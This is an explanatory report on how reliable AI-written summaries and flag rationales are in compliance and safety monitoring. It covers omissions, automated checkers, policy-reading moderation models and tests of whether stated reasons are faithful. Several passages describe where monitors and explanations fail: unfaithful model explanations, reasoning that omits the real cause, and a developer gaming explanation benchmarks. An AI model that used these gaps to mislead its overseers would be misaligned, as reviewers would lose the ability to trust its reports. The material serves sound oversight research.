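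The length of a summary can affect its accuracy more than the length of the record does. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), small models became less accurate towards the end of long summaries, and the length of the source text made little difference. Ramnath and colleagues also found that invented statements and explanations mostly came at the end, often because the model finished with a comment of its own. In the flawed summary, the invented email and the guess at the employee's motive also come at the end.

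These studies used fairly weak models, so the size of the effects has probably changed. A reviewer with ten minutes could still reasonably check the last sentences of the summary first and then read a few exchanges from the middle of the record.

### Why omissions are harder to detect than inventions

A checker can compare a sentence containing an invented fact with the record, but an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. To find an omission, the checker has to go through the record, decide which facts matter, and then see whether the summary contains them. Every summary leaves out nearly all of the record, so deciding which facts matter takes judgement and depends on the rule at issue. The manager's note, for example, is decisive under a rule about clients' data but irrelevant under one about abusive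 language.

Language models have struggled to identify missing text even when the task required no judgement. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on poems, number sequences and code changes with about a tenth of the lines deleted. The models received both the original and the shortened version and had to list the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. When the researchers inserted lines from elsewhere into poems instead of deleting lines, all three models they tested scored nearly 99.5%.

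Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each piece of text in its input, since a gap contains no text to weigh. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 36% on average, which supports this explanation. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single important omission may be especially hard for them to find. All 14 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

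A similar gap appears when models review lists. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer keys with either two wrong entries added or two correct entries removed. The model caught 71% of the additions and 10% of the removals. A model ten times larger narrowed the gap only by proposing many unsupported additions.

Omissions can also be the more common error. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five invented statements. The difference was much smaller in a second evaluation it cites, where 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits had omissions and 42% had invented statements. Medical records differ from chat logs, but a compliance team that checks only for false statements may well be looking for the less common error.

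### How an automated check works

Claim-by-claim checking takes a person far longer than reading the summary, so developers automate it. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, describe a common procedure for records that are too long for the checker to read at once. Software takes each sentence of the summary and finds the *K* sentences in the record that are closest to it in meaning. It adds a few neighbouring sentences to each one to form a passage. A checking model *M* then scores how well each passage supports the summary sentence, and the software keeps the best score:

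score(*s*) = max over *k* of *M*(*s*, passage *k*), for *k* = 1 to *K*.

A checker can apply the same formula to single claims, which is safer when one sentence contains several.

The best-score rule makes sense because one good passage is usually enough to support a claim, but it can fail when another passage contradicts the claim. For example, the claim might be that the employee uploaded the live client file. The passage in which she attaches the file seems to support it, but the notice that the firm's software blocked the upload may be several lines further down. A compliance check should therefore also search for passages that conflict with the claim, and use a window wide enough to include what happened next. Most of the checkers that Mujahid and colleagues tested benefited from wider windows.

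The usual procedure ends by averaging the scores, which suits a comparison of summarisers but not a decision about a person. If nine claims score 1 and a tenth, about an invented email to a personal address, scores 0, the average is still a high 0.9, so the reviewer needs to see which claim failed.

Mujahid and colleagues also rewrote summaries in seven ways that preserved their meaning, such as using synonyms or logically equivalent negations, and ran six widely used checkers on both versions. Every checker wrongly gave some rewrites different scores from the originals. One checker, UniEval, mis-scored equivalent negations in all three kinds of document tested. Checkers were also less reliable on dense claims that resemble many parts of the source, such as "the user mostly tested web pages".

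A developer can give the checking model a list of specific questions instead of asking it for a general score. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a list that covers most of the errors in the client-records case: whether the summary reverses a decision, credits each statement to the right person, copies numbers and dates exactly, and keeps negations and conditions. One revision added checks for outdated versions reported as final, misleading omissions, and jokes or hypotheticals treated as real events. All three seem valuable for compliance, but the share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 78% to 55% after this revision.

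These checks test only what the summary contains. To find omissions, the software has to start from the record. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions, using clinicians' summaries as evidence of what they consider important. For a new patient, the model ranks every sentence in the record by how likely a clinician would be to include it in a summary. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers the top 100 sentences, and the software lists any it misses as possible omissions.

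Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 patients. On average, 5.6 of the ten were meaningful omissions according to at least one clinician, compared with 3.3 for a system in which a language model judged importance directly. The check took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary, which is cheap enough to run on every flagged case.

A firm could train a similar model on its investigators' past case notes, though the model would also learn their habits. If investigators rarely wrote down facts in the employee's favour, the model would rank such facts low. A simpler option is a fixed list of questions for each rule. For a rule on client records, the questions might cover whether the data were real, who told the user to paste them, whether anything left the firm, and whether the user reported the problem. Software can look for the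 answer to each question in the record, then check whether the summary includes it. The list will miss facts that nobody thought to ask about.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested indirectly whether a summary omits a fact. They changed the fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measured how much this lowered the probability a language model assigned to the summary. The probability should drop if the summary contains the fact. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the test distinguished summaries that omitted a fact from those that included it with a score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the text scored 0.64. But the indirect test's score fell to about 0.6 after the researchers corrected for the effect of changes in wording alone. Someone also has to name the fact to check first, which is the hardest part of the problem.

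### How well automated checkers agree with people

In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (Sood, Gardiner and Condell, 2026), two people rechecked 741 decisions by an automated checker on meeting summaries. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.79 to 0.84. The checker's agreement with them was 0.71 to 0.76 on whether a summary was complete, but only 0.57 to 0.63 on whether its statements were true to the source.

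The direction of the disagreements matters more for compliance. When the two people agreed with each other but not with the checker, the checker had accepted something they rejected 87% to 94% of the time. A pass from such a checker is therefore weak evidence, and a team that uses the checker to estimate the quality of its summaries will overestimate it.

Agreement also depends on the type of error. Ramnath and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find the errors their annotators had marked. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's success rates on summaries with and without the error. Random guessing would score about 50%.

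| Error in the summary | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a turn | 83% | 60% |
| Turns in the wrong order | 78% | 73% |
| Speaker's statement presented as fact | 78% | 57% |
| Wrong speaker | 71% | 73% |
| Changed the meaning of a phrase | 55% | 52% |

Both models performed close to chance at detecting changed meanings. This category includes exaggerations and questions turned into statements, and would probably also include a lost negation or an attempt reported as a completed act. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models accept looser wording than the annotators did. Such wording would be acceptable in meeting notes but not in a summary used to decide whether someone uploaded a file. GPT-5 did relatively well on skipped turns, but it only had to tell whether the summary mentioned each turn at all, so this result doesn't show that it can find decisive omissions.

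Khairy and colleagues report better figures for their checker, which identified failures with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.81. However, three instances of another language model produced the reference ratings, which the researchers then audited, so the result largely measures agreement between models. The checker also caught 92% of errors that the researchers had planted in correct answers, though these may be easier to find than errors a summariser makes naturally.

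Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. Two clinicians in Lin and colleagues' study agreed with a kappa of only 0.65 when they judged how fully a summary reflected each sentence of the record. Compliance reviewers may well do no better without written guidance on which omissions count.

### Anthropic's ratings of its own summaries

The most relevant published ratings of summaries used for monitoring come from Anthropic's work on hierarchical summarisation. Members of its safeguards team compared summaries with the original interactions, which involved both real customers and staff testing the company's defences. They rated accuracy and completeness separately as "Yes", "Mostly" (minor deficiencies), "Partially" (major deficiencies) or "No" (misleading content or missing critical information).

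Sumers and colleagues counted a rating of "Mostly" or better as sufficient. By that standard, 96% of the summaries were accurate enough for judging harm and 98% were complete enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), a 2024 model, wrote the summaries, and a current model would probably do better. The post doesn't say how many summaries were rated, so the precision of these figures is unclear. If 4 out of 100 were inaccurate, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 10%, whereas 40 out of 1,000 would narrow the range to about 3% to 5%.

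A 4% failure rate for individual summaries matters more in a usage summary, which draws on many of them. If a model builds one from 200 interaction summaries, about 8 (200 × 0.04) will not be accurate enough and about 4 will be seriously incomplete. Some may have both problems, so about 8 to 12 will have at least one major deficiency. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are accurate enough is 0.96 to the power of 200, or about 0.03%.

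Eight inaccurate exchange summaries may not matter when the usage summary describes a pattern across 200 exchanges. A click farm, for example, would still be recognisable. The errors matter much more when the case depends on a few exchanges. If a breach is confined to three of the 200, the chance that at least one of them has an inaccurate summary is about 12%. It could easily be higher, because unusual exchanges are probably harder to summarise than routine ones.

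The second stage can also add errors. Wan, Vig and colleagues found in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) that merging summaries in a hierarchy made the result less faithful to the source than summarising everything at once. They tested models of the GPT-4o generation, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison on its current summariser.

Usage summaries are also harder to validate than interaction summaries, which a rater can compare with a single exchange. No single passage can confirm a statement such as "the account mainly promotes products on marketplaces", so a rater would have to read all 200 exchanges and form an independent view to test it properly. Instead of reading every exchange, Anthropic's reviewers checked cited and random exchanges if they agreed that the usage summary pointed to a possible violation.

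Sumers and colleagues report that usage summaries were highly reliable in practice. But this procedure mostly tests summaries that make an account look bad, because a reviewer would have had no reason to open the exchanges if the summary made a harmful account look innocent. To find such cases, a developer would have to randomly sample accounts with reassuring summaries and read their original records.

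### How many summaries to check

A team that checks 20 summaries and finds no errors has learned fairly little. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen summaries is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this chance is about 4.9%, so a team that finds no errors in 300 summaries can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3 / *n*.

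| Summaries checked, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. At 15 minutes per summary, 300 checks take 75 hours, which is manageable once but not every week.

The calculation assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the upper bound on the true error rate after a clean sample of 300 is about 1.25%. Checkers are likely to miss a larger share of omissions than of false statements, so they should read the record and write down the facts they consider decisive before they see the summary.

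The team must also choose the 300 from the right population. In the earlier example, with 500 breaches in 1,000,000 interactions, a random sample of 300 from all the traffic would contain 0.15 breaches on average. It could show that the summariser handles ordinary requests well and still reveal almost nothing about how it describes misconduct. A separate sample of 300 flagged cases would reveal more about the summaries reviewers use, and it should include both cases they dismissed and cases they confirmed. If the summarising model or its prompt changes, the old sample is out of date and the team has to draw another.

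## Stating why something was flagged

A summary can be accurate and complete without explaining why the interaction was flagged. The rationale gives that explanation, and software can produce it in several forms. The table shows seven of them for the trader's request, imagined here as "Tell the client to hold his order until our desk has finished buying." The rule and all the numbers are invented.

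| Form | What the reviewer might see |
|---|---|
| Category and score | Stock manipulation: 0.91 (threshold 0.80) |
| Policy clause | Rule 4.2: Staff must not delay a client's order so that the bank can trade first |
| Tagged evidence spans | "hold his order" (delay); "until our desk has finished buying" (bank trades first) |
| Free text | The user wants to hold back a client's order so that the bank can buy at a better price |
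| Word attributions | "finished buying" 0.39; "hold" 0.14; "client" 0.05 |
| Probe reading | 0.87 |
| Contrast case | Not flagged: "Tell the client to hold his order until the market opens" |

### Scores, clauses, quotations and free text

A category and score come straight from a classifier, and software flags the case if the score reaches a threshold. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes the thresholds that the social network Bluesky publishes. A commercial classifier scores each image on 128 classes, and Bluesky's code turns some of the scores into labels. An image gets the self-harm label if its score for that class is at least 0.96. The rationale "Self-harm, 0.97, threshold 0.96" would therefore be entirely faithful, but it wouldn't help a reviewer decide whether the image promotes self-harm or warns against it.

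The threshold for flagging is often hidden. OpenAI's moderation model returns a score for each category, but *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) points out that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable isn't visible. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.91 without the threshold can't tell whether the case was borderline. The score also doesn't necessarily mean a 91% chance of a breach, because most flags can be false alarms when breaches are rare.

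The category name can also mislead, because it looks like the result of applying a rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is never given the policy. It learns from thousands of labelled examples and infers what the unsafe ones have in common. A "stock manipulation" flag from such a classifier therefore means that the request resembles examples with that label.

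Software can look up the category and add its policy clause. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a post that reads "immigrants are parasites". The clause for it describes in general terms dehumanising comparisons with insects. Every post in the category gets the same text, so the reviewer still has to work out which words meet which part of the rule.

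Tagged evidence spans partly do this by matching words in the message to elements of the rule. In the same example, "immigrants" gets the tags "target" and "protected characteristic", and "are parasites" gets "dehumanising comparison". The reviewer can see immediately if an element of the rule has no span. In an experiment, tagged spans made Snapchat's moderators faster, but clauses alone did not. The best model that Calabrese and colleagues could find for producing the tags had an F1 of only 53%, so they used tags based on human annotation. The tags also mark only what supports a breach, so they would not draw attention to the colleague's request for a training example.

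Free text from a language model can explain an implied meaning that no single phrase carries. It can also add details, as in the table, where it supplies a motive (buying at a better price) that the trader never mentioned. Sometimes models leave out too much. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models frequently removed toxic expressions from their explanations. A reviewer who reads that someone "made a derogatory remark" can't judge how serious it was, so the software should quote the words too.

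A good score for a moderation model doesn't imply that its explanations are true. *AdaGuard* (2026), for example, presents a model that writes explanations under policies its users define. The evaluation covers the model's verdicts and whether it identified the right rules, but not whether its explanations were factually correct.

### Attributions, probes and contrast cases

The other three forms try to show what the classifier reacted to. The simplest way to compute a word attribution is to delete a word or phrase and run the classifier again. If *f*(*x*) is the score of the full text, the attribution of phrase *i* is

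*a*(*i*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*).

In the table, deleting "finished buying" lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.52, so the phrase gets an attribution of 0.39. This number is measured on the classifier itself and doesn't depend on another model's account of it. But suppose the trader had also written "let us get our purchases in first", and either phrase alone was enough to keep the score near 0.91. Deleting only one would barely change the score, so both would get attributions close to zero even though together they caused the flag. Attributions also don't explain why a word matters. "Client" might get a high attribution just because many of the violations in the training data involved clients.

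A probe reading comes from an activation probe, like those in the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring. A common kind calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is a list of numbers describing the model's internal activity, *w* and *b* are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A reading of 0.87 means that the activity resembled the activity on examples of violations. It doesn't identify a passage or a rule, and the probe may have reacted to a suspicious topic instead of a breach.

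*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) includes a test that can distinguish a probe that responds to the policy from one that recognises only suspicious content. The test keeps the content the same and changes the policy clause. In one pair, a chatbot suggests downloading an app to track someone's social media, which violates a clause on cybercrime but not one on physical harm. A probe that recognised only suspicious content would give both versions the same reading. Without evidence of this kind, a probe reading is a reason to open a case but weak support for any conclusion about it.

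A contrast case shows a small change that would have removed the flag. To find one, a developer can have a language model edit the text in many small ways, run the classifier on each version and keep the closest one that passes. The developer can also use the most similar past case that the system didn't flag. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* gives a good example in a sample policy on dangerous challenges for teenagers. "Where can I buy Benadryl?" is allowed, but adding "to try the challenge" makes it a violation, which clearly shows that the stated purpose makes the difference.

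A contrast case shows the reviewer only one edit that removes the flag, though others might too. In the trader's case, replacing "client" with "colleague" might also have worked. A contrast case generated from the classifier also shows what the software would leave unflagged, which may not be what the rule permits.

### Reasoning before the verdict or explaining it afterwards

Free-text reasons are sometimes written by a language model after a classifier has flagged the request. The language model receives the label but no information about whether the wording or the client's name caused the flag. It could probably write a convincing justification for a wrong label too.

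In the other, a model reads the written policy and the record, reasons about how the policy applies to the record, and then gives a verdict. Because the reasoning comes first, it can influence the verdict and may be the real reason for it, but only tests can show whether it is.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. It was released in October 2025 in two sizes, with downloadable weights. A bank could give it rule 4.2 and a trader's message, then change the rule the next day without retraining the model. The model outputs its reasoning in one channel and its answer in another. The developer chooses the format of the answer, which can be a 0 or 1, the identifier of the rule, or a record with rule identifiers, a confidence level and a short rationale.

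OpenAI advises developers to have the model "decide, then justify briefly", so the model writes its short rationale after the verdict, even though it reasoned beforehand. A reviewer who sees only the answer channel, and not the earlier reasoning, gets a condensed justification that is closer to an after-the-fact explanation than the design suggests.

The reasoning channel contains more, but it isn't a reliable record either. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning. It developed the approach in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts, so a correct judgment reached for a bad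 reason would presumably have earned the same reward.

It is also unclear how much reasoning improves the verdicts. OpenAI claims that requiring a rationale makes the model reason more carefully, but its guide gives no figures. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort. The extra effort made little difference when each rule stood alone, but it added 5.5 points to the model's score when rules had exceptions and conditions, and 14.5 points when the policy also used unfamiliar concepts. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that reasoning often made image moderation models much slower without making them correspondingly more sensitive to changes in policy. Its own model gave better verdicts after training on concise answers. Reasoning seems most worthwhile for complicated written rules, which compliance policies often contain.

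### Limits of policy-reading models

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model can be too slow and expensive to run on everything. In some areas, OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner. The resulting rationale explains why Safety Reasoner classified the content as a violation, but not why the small classifier selected it.

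When OpenAI gave the larger model several policies at once, the model got the verdict right on all of them for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5's reasoning version and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner.

Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies. The first policy had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all, and the third had a similar structure but used fictional concepts. The models had to name every rule the conversation broke and no others.

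| Share of cases with exactly the right set of rules | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

This is a strict standard, because the average conversation broke about six rules and a model that found five of them scored zero for that case. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, although experts reviewed a sample. The scores show that a reviewer shouldn't treat gpt-oss-safeguard's list of broken rules as complete, but for these reasons they don't show how often it would miss a breach altogether.

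Asking about one rule at a time helped greatly when there were exceptions. The researchers had already gathered the relevant parts of the policy for each question, which probably explains part of the gain. The method also requires many checks, since a policy with 29 rules needs 29 per conversation. A firm could reserve it for cases that are about to reach a reviewer.

The mistakes resemble those in summaries. Models matched keywords without checking whether the speaker was endorsing or rejecting the idea, or whose idea it was. When judging whether an exception applied, they often relied on one phrase that seemed to trigger it and missed context that ruled it out. In the trader's case, a model might see the word "training" and wrongly apply an exception for training material.

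### How the wording of a policy changes flags and reasons

A policy-reading model's results depend on how the policy is written. Majumdar and colleagues tested this on 4,000 Bluesky posts they labelled by hand. They gave models short descriptions of each prohibited category, then added the principles behind the policy, detailed rules with exceptions, or both.

With only the short descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. A category such as "rude" is very broad unless the rules list what doesn't count. The researchers reconstructed part of the detailed rules themselves, because Bluesky doesn't publish its instructions to human moderators.

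Even with the full policy, many flags were wrong. Among 1,000 random posts, 27 were violations. The best model found about 18 of them but also flagged about 15 acceptable posts. Bluesky's existing system found about three and flagged no acceptable posts.

The researchers also asked models to justify their decisions with excerpts from the policy. Gemma 4 never cited half of the 177 rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited nearly half. When the two models disagreed about a post, they tended to cite different clauses. If one labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, the first usually cited the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions. For one crude post about Christ, Gemma focused on the attack on Christians and chose "intolerance", while Qwen focused on the language and chose "rude".

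Two of the researchers then judged which model had the better support in the policy, and their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.25). So a rationale can cite a real clause and apply it sensibly while an equally sensible rationale supports a different verdict. If a reviewer sees only one of them, the case will look more settled than it is.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested how models that judge records of agents' work respond to wording changes that should alter the verdict and to ones that shouldn't. Changing a few words to make a strict policy lenient (from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations", for example) changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost always in the right direction, from unsafe to safe.

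They also reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three annotators confirmed. Moving the exceptions into a separate section at the front had the largest effect in three of the four small models they tested. It changed 6% to 9% of verdicts beyond the variation from repeating the same prompt. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no effect beyond that variation, so better models may largely solve this problem. But Sol still gave conflicting verdicts in about 6% of comparisons between identical runs. A team could run a flagged case several times, using equivalent wordings of the policy, and tell the reviewer if the verdicts differed.

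Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards unsafe. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but corporate policies are full of such details, and they are easy to remove from the prompt.

A model can also take a policy as input without following it closely. Llama Guard 4, a safety model trained on a fixed list of harms, improved when Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy, but still did much worse than the general-purpose model they compared it with. *LPG* (2026) reports a more direct test, which removed only the rules that the content had broken, so the verdict should have changed to safe. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply custom policies, changed its verdict to safe in only 36% of cases.

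OpenAI's advice on writing policies for gpt-oss-safeguard addresses some of these problems. It recommends that developers define key terms, list what is allowed and forbidden, give examples close to the boundary, and state which rule takes priority in a conflict. It also recommends avoiding words like "generally" and "usually" and providing a way to send ambiguous cases to manual review. OpenAI suggests about 400 to 600 tokens per policy, although the model can handle around 10,000. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, however, the detail in Bluesky's full policy of about 3,000 words helped the models. A firm with a long code of conduct could keep its policy both short and detailed by supplying only the rule at issue and all its exceptions.

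### A template for a usable rationale

The following exchange is invented. An adviser at a brokerage asks the firm's AI assistant to write to a man called Dan Reeve: "Can we discuss the bond allocation on my own WhatsApp tonight?" The assistant drafts the message. A minute later she writes, "Scrap that. Ask him to ring the office line," and the assistant drafts a replacement. Software flags the exchange under rule 7.3, which forbids staff to invite clients to discuss business on channels that the firm doesn't record. A vague rationale might read:

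> The user tried to evade monitoring by moving a sensitive client conversation to a private channel. This is a serious violation of the communications policy. Confidence: high.

A usable rationale for the same exchange has five parts.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule element | Rule 7.3 requires an invitation, to a client, to discuss business, on a channel the firm doesn't record |
| Evidence span and location | "Can we discuss the bond allocation on my own WhatsApp tonight?" (message 1, 14:02) |
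| Inference from one to the other | A bond allocation is business, and the firm probably doesn't record a personal WhatsApp account. Sending the draft to a client would complete the invitation |
| Facts pointing the other way | She withdrew the request a minute later: "Scrap that. Ask him to ring the office line" (message 3, 14:03) |
| What the system could not see | Whether she sent either draft, whether Reeve is a client, and whether the firm records her WhatsApp account |

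The vague version sounds more certain because it treats three open questions as settled: whether Reeve is a client, whether the adviser meant to evade monitoring, and whether she went through with it. With the fuller version, the reviewer knows to look for Reeve in the client list and check the adviser's sent messages. If she sent only the second draft, the reviewer can probably close the case.

Before a reviewer sees any of this, software can run a simple text search to confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the message cited. The inference has its own line because a person needs to judge it. The model should search the whole exchange for contrary facts and be free to answer "none found", because it may offer trivial excuses if it must always supply something.

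The five parts give the case for and against a breach, but they don't show what triggered the flag. If a classifier selected the exchange first, the software should copy the classifier's name, score and threshold from the log onto a separate line.

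## Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

A log can show which classifier flagged an exchange and what score it gave, but not which part of the text produced the score. The rationale should identify that part, but a reviewer can't tell whether it's right just by reading it. To find out, someone has to change the text and check whether the flag changes.

### How a convincing reason can be wrong

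In an invented case, an analyst at an investment bank pastes an email into the firm's AI assistant and types, "Shorten this so I can send it to my brother, he's curious about the deal." A leak classifier scores the exchange 0.92, above its threshold of 0.80. A language model then receives the exchange and the label "leak". It writes that the analyst intends to share deal information with a relative, and quotes "send it to my brother" as evidence.

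The rationale is convincing and the quotation is real, but the classifier reacted mainly to the word "confidential" in the email's footer. The bank's mail system adds the footer, "This message is confidential", to every email, and many of the leaks in the classifier's training data were pasted emails with similar footers. The language model picked out the part of the exchange that most resembled a leak, as a sensible person might have done.

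A model that explains its own verdict is better placed to give the real reason, but it can also give the wrong one. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) found that faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation, and concluded that such explanations shouldn't be trusted in general. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary, naturally worded prompts, though less of it in models trained to reason at length.

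### Deleting the quoted evidence

The deletion method behind word attributions can also test a quotation. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for this. If *f* is the flag score, *x* the record and *r* the quoted evidence, then

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*).

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the classifier's score when the quotation is removed, so a large value suggests that the quotation mattered. Sufficiency is the fall when the classifier sees only the quotation, so a small value is better, despite the name.

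| Text the classifier receives | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole exchange | 0.92 |
| The exchange without "send it to my brother" | 0.88 |
| The exchange without "confidential" | 0.31 |
| Only "send it to my brother" | 0.24 |
| Only "This message is confidential" | 0.79 |

The rationale named the wrong cause. Removing the quotation lowers the score by only 0.04 (its comprehensiveness), and the classifier would still have flagged the exchange. Deleting one word that the rationale never mentions lowers the score by 0.61, to well below the threshold. Sufficiency, which measures how far the score drops when only the selected text is kept, supports the same conclusion. The drop is 0.68 for the quotation and 0.13 for the footer.

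Deleting any long passage may lower the model's score, so DeYoung and colleagues also deleted random words for comparison. They tested two ways of finding the words that mattered to a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. One used the model's attention. The other, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on many edited copies of the text. The attention-based choices agreed better with the passages that people had marked as evidence (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect). But deleting LIME's choices lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for the attention-based choices and 0.06 for random words. The choices that looked better to people were therefore less faithful to the model. This doesn't always happen, since LIME did better on both measures in a fact-checking task.

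The main weakness of deletion tests is that the edited text may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) gives the example of a model that distinguishes cows from camels in photographs. If a tester paints the sky a single colour, the classification may change drastically because the picture now looks strange, even if the sky was irrelevant. Similarly, part of the fall to 0.31 could come from the broken sentence "This message is". Sufficiency is probably even more vulnerable, because a classifier trained on whole exchanges receives only five words.

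Training the classifier on edited texts is one remedy. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found that this made such texts much less unfamiliar to the model. A firm that buys its classifier usually can't retrain it, but it can replace words instead of deleting them. *LIME-LLM* (2026) notes that deleting a slur can turn a sentence into nonsense, and uses a language model to substitute a neutral term. On a hate-speech dataset, this method scored 0.627 and ordinary LIME scored 0.336, where random guessing would score 0.5. The bank's tester could change "confidential" to "routine" and, in a separate test, remove the whole footer. If the classifier's score falls to about 0.3 both times, broken grammar is unlikely to be the explanation.

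A developer can also game these measures. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised one system's comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 without changing how well it did its task. With words chosen at random as the "explanation", comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65. The trick is to have the system recognise inputs with gaps and answer them differently. A good deletion score from a vendor is therefore weak evidence, unless the edited inputs read like normal text.

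### Changing one fact at a time

A counterfactual edit changes a fact but leaves the record readable. If the classifier's score depends on who would receive the email, changing "my brother" to "my manager" should lower it. If the score stays near 0.9, the rationale is wrong that the recipient mattered.

Changing one detail of a prompt can reveal an influence that the model's explanation leaves out. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

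A general method tests whether a model's explanations cite the facts that affect its answers. For each question, a second language model lists the facts and writes versions in which one fact is changed or removed. The model under test answers every version 50 times. The researchers measure how much each edit shifts the distribution of answers and how often the explanations cite the edited fact as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the facts with the largest effects, and negative if they tend to cite those with smaller effects.

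| | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The ranking is unreliable because each task had only 30 questions. On the social-bias questions, the plausible range for GPT-3.5's score was 0.42 to 1.00, and for GPT-4o's it was 0.24 to 0.86. The models are also old. The individual failures are more informative than the scores. In one medical question, a young woman collapses at cheerleading practice. Of all the facts in the question, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of that effect.

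Another failure is closer to what a flagging system might do. Researchers described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, one of whom had asked for help with measurements, and asked models which man was "generally incompetent". The models nearly always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the evidence was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of wealth, the evidence was just as ambiguous, but both GPT models frequently picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had therefore contributed to the refusals, probably through safety training, and the explanations left it out. A classifier that reacts to a sensitive topic could similarly come with a rationale about something else.

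An edit that removes a flag doesn't prove that the edited word was the reason for it. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) searched for words in a prompt that led a model to write toxic text. A prompt beginning "A cute little girl and her piglet" produced toxic output from the model OLMo in 26 of 100 runs. Hiding "piglet" cut this to 1, but hiding "and" cut it to 4, which was also below the study's threshold. A tester who stopped at the first edit that worked might report that "and" was the reason. It is safer to try several edits to the same fact and report how much each one changes the score.

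### Predicting the next verdict

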